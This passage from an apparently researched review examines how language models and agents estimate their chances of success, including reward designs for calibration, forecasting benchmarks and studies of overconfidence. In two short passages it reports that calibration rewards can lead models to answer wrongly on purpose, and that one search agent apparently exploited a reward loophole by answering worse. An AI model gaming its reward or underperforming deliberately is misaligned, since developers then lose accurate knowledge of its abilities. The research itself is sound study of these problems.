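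The researchers didn't test this argument about incentives by training models under different grading rules. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains overconfident odds, because a model can answer every question and still say "10%" when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Ordinary grading neither rewards nor penalizes a model for stating those odds honestly.

### Why long tasks might teach calibration anyway

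Long tasks give a model more reason to judge its chances. An agent repairing a program has to decide whether to continue with its current approach, try another, or ask for help. If it can't recognize a hopeless approach, it will waste time and fail tasks it could have completed. Training that rewards only success should therefore favor agents that judge their chances well, even if nobody asks them for a probability. A comment in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that overconfidence makes AI systems less capable because they start plans that turn out badly for them.

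Even when failure carries no penalty, an attempt can lower an agent's expected reward by using up time needed for a better one. Suppose an agent has time either to finish its current repair, which has a 20% chance of working, or to start again with a 50% chance. If it believes the current repair has an 80% chance, it will continue, and its expected reward will be 0.2 instead of 0.5. Over thousands of tasks, training will discourage that mistake.

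However, an agent only needs to rank approaches correctly to choose between them. An agent that overestimates every approach's odds by 30 points will make the same choice as one with accurate estimates. This part of the argument is therefore a reason to expect better discrimination between approaches, but not a smaller overconfidence gap.

A uniform bias does lead to worse choices when one of the options carries a fixed penalty. If success earns a reward r and finishing an attempt incurs a penalty k, the agent should continue only when its chance of success is above k/r, and an agent that overestimates all its chances will continue too often. Accurate odds also matter for deciding whether to ask for help if each question is penalized; otherwise, the agent should ask whenever help might be useful. Training that penalizes the use of time, computing or human attention should therefore improve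 calibration more than training that rewards only success. Even then, an agent could learn to make good choices without learning to state accurate odds.

Some evidence suggests that capability training improves self-assessment. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing*, the model gave "no answer" to the hardest problem instead of inventing a proof. OpenAI's Noam Brown also describes a skeptic who sent him the same problem after every release of a reasoning model. Earlier models had given wrong solutions, but the new one recognized that it couldn't solve the problem. Team members told Scientific American they had used general-purpose methods, which they hoped would work outside math.

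These two examples come from OpenAI, which built the model, and they don't show how often the model gave up on problems it could have solved. It is also unclear whether OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting failure. A later OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, was still very overconfident about resolving open conjectures.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models were better calibrated than other models and that their calibration improved as they reasoned. Qwen3 was much better calibrated with its thinking mode on. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning, so the researchers attribute the benefit to the reasoning rather than to anything unique to reasoning models. Success-only training might therefore help indirectly, by teaching models to reason at length. In Damani and colleagues'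 experiment, though, asking the success-only model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In *Blind Spots*, further training on command-line tasks made a small model more successful and somewhat less confident, but its estimates were still more than 20 points too high.

Other results on agents are less favorable. Reasoning models were no better than others at predicting their success on Barkan and colleagues' long coding tasks. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models during a task whether they could still finish it within a fixed budget. In failed runs of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, models still answered "feasible" more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when giving up could save little. Li and colleagues' web research agents often changed course, but their early estimates also predicted success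 poorly.

Hathidara ran the closest thing to a direct test, training a 7-billion-parameter agent on simulated household tasks carried out by typed commands. The comparison version was rewarded for completing tasks and for writing its confidence in the right format, but not for being accurate in that confidence. Over the first three steps of a task, its AUROC rose by only 0.019 (95% interval −0.010 to 0.051), while four versions that were also rewarded for accurate confidence improved by 0.048 to 0.101. The experiment used a small model, a short training run and one random seed, so it can't rule out a larger effect in the agents that companies train for much longer. But so far there is little evidence that training agents only to succeed makes their stated odds accurate.

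### Adding the odds to the reward

The alternative is to reward accurate odds directly. Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence q after each answer and gave it this reward:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer's chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

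p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term penalizes inaccurate odds and is zero when q equals p. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated odds | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

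If the model states accurate odds, its expected reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is correct, so answers that are more likely to be correct still earn more. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average, while one with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09 on average.

Without the correctness term, the model could get the best possible score, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% odds that it is right. Under the squared error alone, an answer with honest odds of 60% scores −0.24 on average. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could lead models to give wrong answers on purpose.

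Not every proper scoring rule can replace the squared error, either. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors without limit and also penalizes uncertain answers heavily. If it replaces the squared error, a model therefore gets a higher reward on average for a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence than for an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success.

However, the reward doesn't teach a model to decline. An attempt with honest odds has an expected score of p², which is never lower than the 0 given for "I don't know". The model learns to report low odds of success, but a person or another program still has to act on them.

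### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained one model on the HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 math problems. They tested each on its own kind of question and on five or six other datasets. For comparison, they trained a separate model to judge the answers of the success-only model.

| | Own kind: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Other sets: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
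|---|---|---|
| **Trained on HotpotQA** | | |
| Before training | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Success only | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Success only, separate judge | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| Success and odds | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |
| **Trained on math** | | |
| Before training | 56.1% / 0.39 / 0.56 | 47.8% / 0.45 / 0.53 |
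| Success only | 72.9% / 0.26 / 0.47 | 52.5% / 0.49 / 0.52 |
| Success only, separate judge | 72.9% / 0.10 / 0.78 | 52.5% / 0.33 / 0.55 |
| Success and odds | 72.7% / 0.10 / 0.67 | 50.9% / 0.25 / 0.60 |

Rewarding accurate odds greatly reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on the familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, improved less. On HotpotQA, the Brier score was 0.21, not much better than the 0.235 the model would have gotten by always stating its average accuracy of 62%. In math, the separate judge had better discrimination.

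On unfamiliar questions, the model trained to state its odds was better calibrated than the separate judge, but its ECE was still high, at 0.21 to 0.25. The model could also be confident in several incompatible answers. When the researchers sampled different answers to the same question, its confidence in them should have totaled at most 100%. The total was close to that limit on HotpotQA but often exceeded it elsewhere.

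The trained model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its odds. Without this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The model rewarded only for success had an ECE of 0.34 even when it wrote the same kind of analysis. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning.

Guo, Gu and colleagues used the same reward on another model and got a similar result. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers in which the model stated more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

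Ma and colleagues argue that training a model for accuracy still conflicts with training it for calibration. This is compatible with the result that accurate answers and accurate odds together earn the most reward, because a model can have trouble reaching that combination during training. Their method, DCPO, applies the reward for correctness to the text of the answer and the reward for calibration to the stated odds. When Wang, Luo and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, separating the rewards had no clear advantage: DCPO had a slightly better ECE on math (0.12 against 0.14) but a worse AUROC (0.78 against 0.82), with almost the same accuracy.

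Hathidara scored the confidence an agent stated at every step against whether the attempt eventually succeeded, because the agent's odds concern the whole task. In the household tasks, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent also got better at telling successes from failures, mostly by recognizing at the first step which tasks it would fail. Training helped much less with telling successful and failed attempts at the same task apart. An agent trained this way might know which tasks to hand to a person, but it could still miss that a particular attempt was going wrong.

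### Different targets before and after reasoning

Training should use different targets for the estimates a model gives before and after it attempts a problem. Suppose a model solves a math problem in six of ten attempts. Before each attempt, the accurate estimate is 60%. Once it has an answer, the model should state high odds if the answer is right and low odds if it is wrong. A model trained to state 60% after every answer would learn to ignore evidence from its own work.

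In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues' method, the model gives both estimates in the same response. Training compares the first with the share of attempts that succeed and the second with the correctness of the particular answer, using squared error for both, and also rewards correct answers. The table shows results on math problems with numerical answers. For CALIBER, the ECE and AUROC refer to the second estimate.

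| | 7 billion parameters: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | 30 billion parameters: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 76.1% / 0.208 / 0.644 | 75.1% / 0.137 / 0.609 |
| Success only | 78.9% / 0.211 / 0.502 | 83.3% / 0.162 / 0.528 |
| Odds before reasoning only | 80.1% / 0.070 / 0.681 | 82.8% / 0.023 / 0.508 |
| Odds after answering only | 78.6% / 0.092 / 0.753 | 82.6% / 0.029 / 0.807 |
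| CALIBER | 78.0% / 0.028 / 0.806 | 81.7% / 0.022 / 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly helped the smaller model. On the larger one, it did about as well as Damani and colleagues' reward (the "after answering only" row). The figures for all the methods may be slightly too good, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which version of each trained model to report.

The larger model trained only to state odds before reasoning had a very low ECE, but its AUROC was close to chance. It had apparently learned to give nearly the same estimate for every problem. This is a concern because in-advance estimates matter most when a model decides whether to start a task. The main results don't score CALIBER's in-advance estimates, so they don't show whether adding the second estimate solves the problem.

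To test whether the targets mattered, the researchers swapped them. On math, the smaller model did about equally well either way. On three other sets of questions, both models had a lower ECE with the original targets. On very hard science questions, for example, the 30-billion-parameter model's ECE was 0.025 with the original targets and 0.143 with the swapped ones.

Calibration remained poor on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which both models answered only about 5% correctly. CALIBER's ECE there was 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger one, much lower than the 0.79 and 0.94 after success-only training. But both models still stated odds that were much too high, given how rarely they were right.

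*RL-ARC* (2026) also uses two confidence statements, one about the reasoning and one about the answer itself.

### Models that rarely try low odds

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses that a model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that this makes overconfidence hard to remove. They sampled ten answers per math question from three models, including Qwen3-8B, and fewer than 5% of the answers came with stated odds below 50%. Most wrong answers also came with high stated odds. The researchers call this starting distribution of stated odds the model's confidence prior.

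The strength of training's push toward a particular number is the probability that the model states it, multiplied by the difference between that number's expected reward and the average reward. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, can state either 90% or 30%, and is rewarded for low squared error. The expected squared error is 0.57 for 90% and 0.21 for 30%. If the model states each equally often, the push toward 30% is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. If it states 90% in 99 of 100 answers, the push is only about 0.0036, or about 25 times weaker. The model therefore learns to state 30% more slowly when it overstates its chances more often.

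Qwen3-8B kept giving a few high confidence numbers when the researchers trained it with Damani and colleagues' reward. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. After training, the model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples with a wide range of odds before reinforcement learning starts. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and assign each answer a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. Because 61% of these targets are exactly 0% or 100%, the researchers select equal numbers of examples for each target value. The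 model learns to state odds from all the selected examples but learns reasoning only from those with correct answers.

| Qwen3-8B | Math: ECE / AUROC | General reasoning: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 / 0.719 | 0.469 / 0.657 |
| Success only | 0.315 / 0.732 | 0.515 / 0.642 |
| Success and odds | 0.145 / 0.824 | 0.312 / 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then success and odds | 0.086 / 0.863 | 0.182 / 0.713 |

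The remedy improved both measures for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, without lowering average accuracy. But even without CalibSFT, the original reward raised AUROC on math from 0.72 to 0.82, a better result than the researchers' account of training suggests. The reward still helps when a model starts with a narrow range of odds, though it can achieve less.

Finlay and colleagues had a related problem with in-advance estimates. Their training method compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens those with above-average rewards. All the attempts share one target for the in-advance estimate, so if the estimates are nearly identical, the rewards are too, and the model has little to learn from. When they trained everything together from the start, the estimates collapsed to a few values and never recovered. They solved this by first training the in-advance estimates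 separately, for 400 of the 500 training steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one. The right reward is not always enough, because the model also has to try a range of estimates.

### Reasons for developers to train for it

Companies that sell agents to businesses have a reason to want accurate odds. Hathidara, who works at the business software company SAP, describes using an agent's confidence to decide whether to let it continue, check its work or hand the task to a person. Companies could also save money by using accurate odds to send only the hardest questions to a more expensive model, and Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this use.

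Accurate odds can also improve a model's answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to a question and took a vote. Weighting each answer by its stated confidence was more accurate than counting the votes equally, so even developers who care only about capability have a reason to train for calibration.

Developers may also need models that state accurate odds in order to train other models. A program can check a numerical answer or run a test on code, but it can't easily grade a proof or an open-ended essay, so developers often use another model as the judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that such judges should give accurate probabilities, so that scores mean the same thing across different questions and an uncertain judge doesn't give a confident but wrong reward. That would encourage developers to calibrate the judges, though calibrated judges wouldn't necessarily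 make the agents they help train better at estimating their own chances.

This training also has drawbacks. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA tests, the model that analyzed its uncertainty averaged 249 tokens per answer, compared with 92 for the success-only model. Without the analysis, the average was 113. A company may also get little public credit for better calibration while popular benchmarks reward only right answers.

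OpenAI trained o3 to admit failure and GPT-5 to confess errors, but this related training doesn't score a stated probability of success against the outcome. Cohere's researchers applied such scoring to the company's own model designs, but they don't say in their paper that Cohere uses the method in the products it sells. There is no known public report of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google using the method to train a released model.

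Without such information, outsiders can't tell why some commercial models are better calibrated than others. Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models tended to predict their successes better. This pattern could be a side effect of training for capability, or it could equally be the result of calibration training that Anthropic hasn't described.

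## Whether calibration carries over to new tasks without feedback

A model that attempts thousands of coding tasks in training could learn how often it solves them, but it may later face a plan unlike any of those tasks, with only one chance to carry it out. Its estimate of its chance of success will be accurate only if what it learned from familiar tasks also holds for the new one. Training results so far give reason to doubt that it will. The models that Damani and colleagues rewarded for accurate odds still had large calibration errors on unfamiliar questions. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, also often lost its calibration on such questions.

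### What feedback adds

Suppose a model states a 90% chance of success on each of ten similar tasks, but its true chance is 60%. It will probably succeed about six times. If its true chance were 90%, it would succeed six times or fewer in only 1.3% of such series, so six successes in ten are strong evidence that its estimate is too high. The model can then lower its estimate for the next task of that kind to about 60%, even without knowing why it fails.

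A single failure is much weaker evidence than a series of results. One failure is four times as likely if the true chance of success is 60% as if it is 90%, while a series of six successes and four failures is about 22 times as likely. If a plan ends at the first failure, even this weak evidence comes too late for the model to use.

A plan with several steps can make the problem worse. If any failed step ends the plan, a model still working on it has had only successes. Each success is 1.5 times as likely if the model's true chance per step is 90% than if it is 60%, so five in a row are almost eight times as likely. A model with a 60% chance per step will rarely get that far, but if it does, its record will be misleadingly good.

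Feedback from earlier tasks can still help if those tasks resemble the new one. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports that recalibrating AI forecasts with Platt scaling improved their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Removing a uniform bias of about 13 percentage points would improve the score by the same amount.

### Search tools and code tools

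Some tools give an agent a little feedback while it works. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs the agent's Python code and returns the result or an error message. They tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without tools, with a prompt telling it to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning on using the tool. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

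| Questions (tool) | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 contest math (code) | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 contest math (code) | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (code) | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while the code interpreter made it less confident in them. The researchers attribute this to the fact that faulty code often produces an error, while a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. An agent may then trust its answer more because it has searched. They didn't test this explanation, and the two tools were used on different subjects. Even with the code interpreter, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was still at least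 86%.

Xuan and colleagues then trained three search agents, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, to state accurate odds. The agents answered factual questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When rewarded only for success, the smallest model answered 43.1% of Natural Questions correctly. With Damani and colleagues' reward, it answered only 22.3% correctly. Under that reward, a right answer with stated odds of 0% earns no more than a wrong answer with the same odds, and Xuan and colleagues believe the agent exploited this instead of answering well.

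Their own reward keeps right and wrong answers apart. With stated odds q, a right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one earns −β₂q², where β₁ and β₂ set the weight of the odds. A right answer therefore always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. If both weights equal β and the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p + β[p² − (q − p)²],

which is highest when the stated odds are accurate.

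The next table compares this reward with success-only training, first on questions like those in training and then on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions that the agents hadn't trained on.

| Agent | Natural Questions, success only: ECE / AUROC | Natural Questions, success and odds: ECE / AUROC | SimpleQA, success only: ECE / AUROC | SimpleQA, success and odds: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
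| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.528 / 0.600 | 0.303 / 0.699 | 0.610 / 0.702 | 0.192 / 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.363 / 0.563 | 0.238 / 0.637 | 0.441 / 0.776 | 0.150 / 0.837 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.452 / 0.634 | 0.272 / 0.724 | 0.287 / 0.874 | 0.106 / 0.929 |

The improvement carried over fully to the new questions, where accuracy changed by less than two points. But the new questions were also short and factual, and the agents answered them with the same search tool and copy of Wikipedia. The agents may also have learned something simpler than how to give graded odds. Their ECE and Brier scores were nearly identical (0.192 and 0.191 for the smallest agent on SimpleQA), as would happen if they nearly always stated odds close to 0% or 100%.

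The trained agents were also better calibrated than the success-only agents when searching the live web, where results are noisier, and they were about as accurate. Xuan and colleagues report gains in math too, but for that test they appear to have trained a separate agent on math problems with the same reward. The math result shows that the training method works in a second domain, but not that an agent calibrated on factual searches would be calibrated in math. The math agent's calibration error remained high, especially on the contest problems.

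### Forecasting events that happen only once

Forecasting more closely resembles a plan that a model can try only once, because nobody can practice on a particular election or United Nations vote. Researchers can still measure a forecaster's accuracy by pooling its estimates for many different events.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on some of these tests. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024,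 so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

In all four of Metaculus's quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots. Bots have since improved. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition games and warns that AI agents are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

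Most of the top systems are specialized and combine language models with search and other tools. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

ForecastBench also helps forecasters a great deal on its market questions by showing them the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, which is roughly the crowd's probability estimate at that time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with that price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none did significantly better. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, still less than the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it. Those models had no access to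 news, so systems that can search may depend less on the price. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

AI forecasters can also give estimates that don't follow from their own analysis. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes four cases from an audit of 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million votes in the primary by 1.22, the historical ratio of general election votes to primary votes, and got 1.34 million. It then dismissed the ratio as unstable and gave a 25% chance, but more than 2 million people voted.

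The same agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution by the end of the year, though it had correctly described how one might pass. It gave a 10% chance that the United States or Venezuela would confirm direct contact, and the two presidents spoke the next month. In the fourth case, it was overconfident in the ordinary sense. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value, but the peso lost about 5%.

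Because the auditors looked only at the agent's worst forecasts, these cases don't show how often it makes such errors. Even a well-calibrated forecaster's 8% estimates should come true about one time in twelve. "Underconfident" describes only the agent's trust in its own reasoning. An 8% chance that a resolution will pass is a 92% chance that it won't, so the agent was also overconfident about the outcome.

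### Why an agent's own plans are harder to forecast

An agent can usually start from a market price, a poll or a history of similar events when forecasting a public event, but it may have none of these when predicting whether its own plan will succeed. The ForecastBench results show how much a good starting estimate can improve a forecast.

Forecasting companies also get feedback that an agent with a single plan doesn't. They can test a system on a past event using only the information available beforehand, then erase its memory of the attempt and repeat the question to see which changes would have improved the forecast. The system can in effect practice on hundreds of past elections before it forecasts a new one.

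Whether an agent's plan works also depends on what the agent does, so to estimate the plan's chances, the agent has to predict its own mistakes, including those it won't notice. The estimate is also conditional, because it is about how likely the plan is to work if the agent goes ahead with it. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions, and the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but they expect gradual improvement.

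Forecasting skill doesn't carry over equally well to questions about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. By contrast, models usually overestimate their own chances of success on a particular task.

Choosing between plans adds another bias. Suppose an agent considers three plans that each have a 50% chance of success, and its estimate for each is equally likely to be 30%, 50% or 70%. Its estimates are correct on average. But if it chooses the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 63%, because the agent tends to choose a plan it has overrated. Forecasters avoid this bias in tournaments that make them answer every question, since they can't pick only the events that look most likely.

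### Confident guesses about a hidden royal piece

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested models' beliefs at the moment they acted, using a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. All the pieces are visible, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to any other piece, and can do so again 15 moves later. The model played against a simple program that followed fixed rules. On each turn, it chose a move and gave its probabilities for which enemy piece was royal.

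The table shows how often a captured piece turned out to be royal when the model had given it at least a 50% chance.

| Model | Royal pieces / confident captures | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% (0.3–8.6%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% (4.0–39.9%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29.2% (14.9–49.2%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer responses allowed | 4 of 10 | 40.0% (16.8–68.7%) |
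| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% (21.5–78.5%) |

Flash-Lite's result was consistent across two batches of games (0 of 22 and 1 of 40). The other samples are small, and only the difference between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically clear. Captures are also a biased sample of the models' beliefs, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the royal one. But Flash-Lite's probabilities on turns in general were also worse than if it had given every enemy piece the same chance.

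Flash-Lite may simply be badly calibrated at everything, since it had the worst Brier score of the fifteen models on ConfidenceBench. Joshi disputes this explanation because about 99% of the model's excess error at captures came from high-confidence captures. But squared error would produce a similar concentration in almost any overconfident model, since a miss at 70% adds 49 times as much to the score as a miss at 10%.

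The game was also nearly impossible to predict. No method that Joshi tried, including a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat equal odds once the royal piece could have moved. A well-calibrated model would therefore have spread its probability widely and rarely reached 50% for any piece. The experiment mainly tests whether a model lowers its confidence when the answer is unpredictable, which Flash-Lite often failed to do.

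The game did give the models some feedback. Capturing the royal piece ends the game, so if play continued after a capture, the model's guess had been wrong. But Flash-Lite made only 62 confident captures in 80 games, so it had little chance to notice a pattern within any one game.

Winning can also be misleading feedback. In one game, Flash-Lite assigned two pieces a 70% and a 20% chance of being royal, and assigned no probability to a third. It captured the third piece for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was royal. A model that learned only from the result would have no basis for correcting those probabilities.

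### How far people's training carries over

People can become better calibrated with training, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to other tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each one. Their calibration improved considerably, with almost all of the gain coming after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

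The quick improvement suggests that participants mostly learned a simple correction. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives an example: a person who finds they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure can start saying 65% instead. The correction will work on a new task only if the person is overconfident by a similar amount there. If their confidence is already accurate on the new task, the correction will make them underconfident.

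Kahneman and Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the soundness of professionals' intuitions depends on how predictable their environment is and whether they have had the chance to learn its patterns, which takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. They considered firefighting fairly predictable and long-term political events almost unpredictable.

A model can't get such practice on a plan it can try only once, even if an experienced planner could predict the result. In Joshi's game, practice might not have helped much, because the hidden piece was so hard to predict. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitive judgments. A model can also calculate its odds from the success rates of similar plans, as good forecasters do, provided it doesn't then override the result with an unreliable intuition.

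### How much a general correction could achieve

The best reason to expect calibration to transfer is that a model could learn how often it succeeds at unfamiliar tasks that look promising, and apply that to a plan it has never tried. A model trained on many kinds of task has encountered each kind for the first time at some point. If it succeeded on only 60% of the new tasks that it rated at 90%, it could learn to lower its estimate to 60% the next time it would have given a new task 90%, without any feedback on that task. The forecasting results suggest that this is possible, because the best systems do well on many kinds of one-time event.

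A rough correction could also help because models' errors tend to go in the same direction. In Hsiao's tests, a general warning about overconfidence improved the calibration of all ten models. Simple limits may help too. In one Metaculus bot tournament, prizewinners who capped their most extreme forecasts tended to score higher than those who didn't, perhaps because a very confident forecaster can lose a season's gains by misreading one question.

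A model might also estimate the odds of an unfamiliar plan by dividing it into familiar steps. If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the whole plan has a 77% chance. But the estimates for the steps must be very accurate. If each step really has a 90% chance, the plan has only a 59% chance, so an error of 5 points per step becomes an error of 18 points for the plan. The model also has to think of every step that could fail.

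The main argument against transfer is that the same model needs very different corrections on different tasks. In Shen's tests, the smaller Gemma 3 was much less overconfident on science questions than on TruthfulQA. Lowering its confidence enough to correct it on the science questions would still leave it overconfident by roughly 30 points on TruthfulQA. To apply the right correction, the model would have to identify the kind of question, and it might fail to do so on an unfamiliar task.

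The new tasks a model is given in training may also be unrepresentative of those it is given later. Developers choose training tasks that they can grade and that the model can sometimes solve. A model could learn how often its first attempts at such tasks succeed and still greatly overestimate its chances on a plan that wasn't selected this way.

Even a correction of the right size wouldn't help the model choose between plans, since recalibration doesn't improve discrimination. To tell which plans will fail, the model has to recognize the signs of failure in a particular kind of plan, and Kahneman and Klein think people need practice and feedback to learn such patterns.

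The argument against transfer has more support when new tasks differ greatly from the training tasks. Xuan and colleagues' agents kept their improved calibration on new factual questions, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants lost theirs on some tasks, even after extensive training. Calibration training will therefore probably make a model less overconfident on tasks similar to those it trained on, but it gives much less reason to trust the model when it rates a new kind of plan as likely to succeed.

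Most transfer tests have used short questions, so a better test would use long tasks. Researchers could train an agent to estimate its chances of success accurately on some kinds of work, such as repairing software and searching the web, but not others. They could then give it one attempt at each of several hundred tasks of the other kinds, without telling it any of the results. If its estimates were accurate on these tasks, it would have learned something about its own chances that doesn't depend on practice with the task.

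## Why the studies differ on the size of the overconfidence

When researchers asked models to estimate their chances of success before coding or command-line tasks, the estimates were 13 to 77 percentage points too high. The table compares two studies. Barkan and colleagues also found overconfidence in every model, but they plotted the gaps without giving exact figures.

| Study | Model | When asked | Actual success | Gap |
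|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Blind Spots*, easier terminal tasks | GLM-5.2 | Before | 73% | +13 |
| | Tmax-9B | Before | 55% | +22 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | Before | 42% | +38 |
| *Blind Spots*, harder terminal tasks | GLM-5.2 | Before | 62% | +15 |
| | Tmax-9B | Before | 32% | +24 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | Before | 22% | +41 |
| Kaddour and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.2-Codex | Before / after | 35% | +35 / +38 |
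| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Before / after | 27% | +37 / +34 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | Before / after | 22% | +77 / +55 |

The two studies differ less than the range suggests. Where models succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks, their advance predictions exceeded their success rates by 24, 35, 37 and 41 points. The exception is Gemini 3 Pro, which had a gap of 77 points because it gave almost every task a 99% chance of success.

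### How the gap grows as success falls

In a straight-line fit to the nine results where models estimated their chances in advance, overconfidence rises by about 8 points for each 10-point fall in success rate, or by about 5 points without Gemini. Most of this trend comes from differences between models. On the easier terminal tasks, for example, the weaker models succeeded much less often than GLM-5.2 but gave themselves only slightly lower chances of success.

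The gap grew much less when the same model moved to harder tasks, rising by only 1 to 2 points for each 10-point fall in success between the two terminal benchmarks. Other models lower their confidence far less as tasks get harder. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer physics questions and state its confidence. Its accuracy fell from 72.0% on high school questions to 43.3% on expert ones, while its expected calibration error rose from 20.6 to 43.4 points, an increase of about 8 points for each 10-point fall in accuracy.

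### The hard-easy effect

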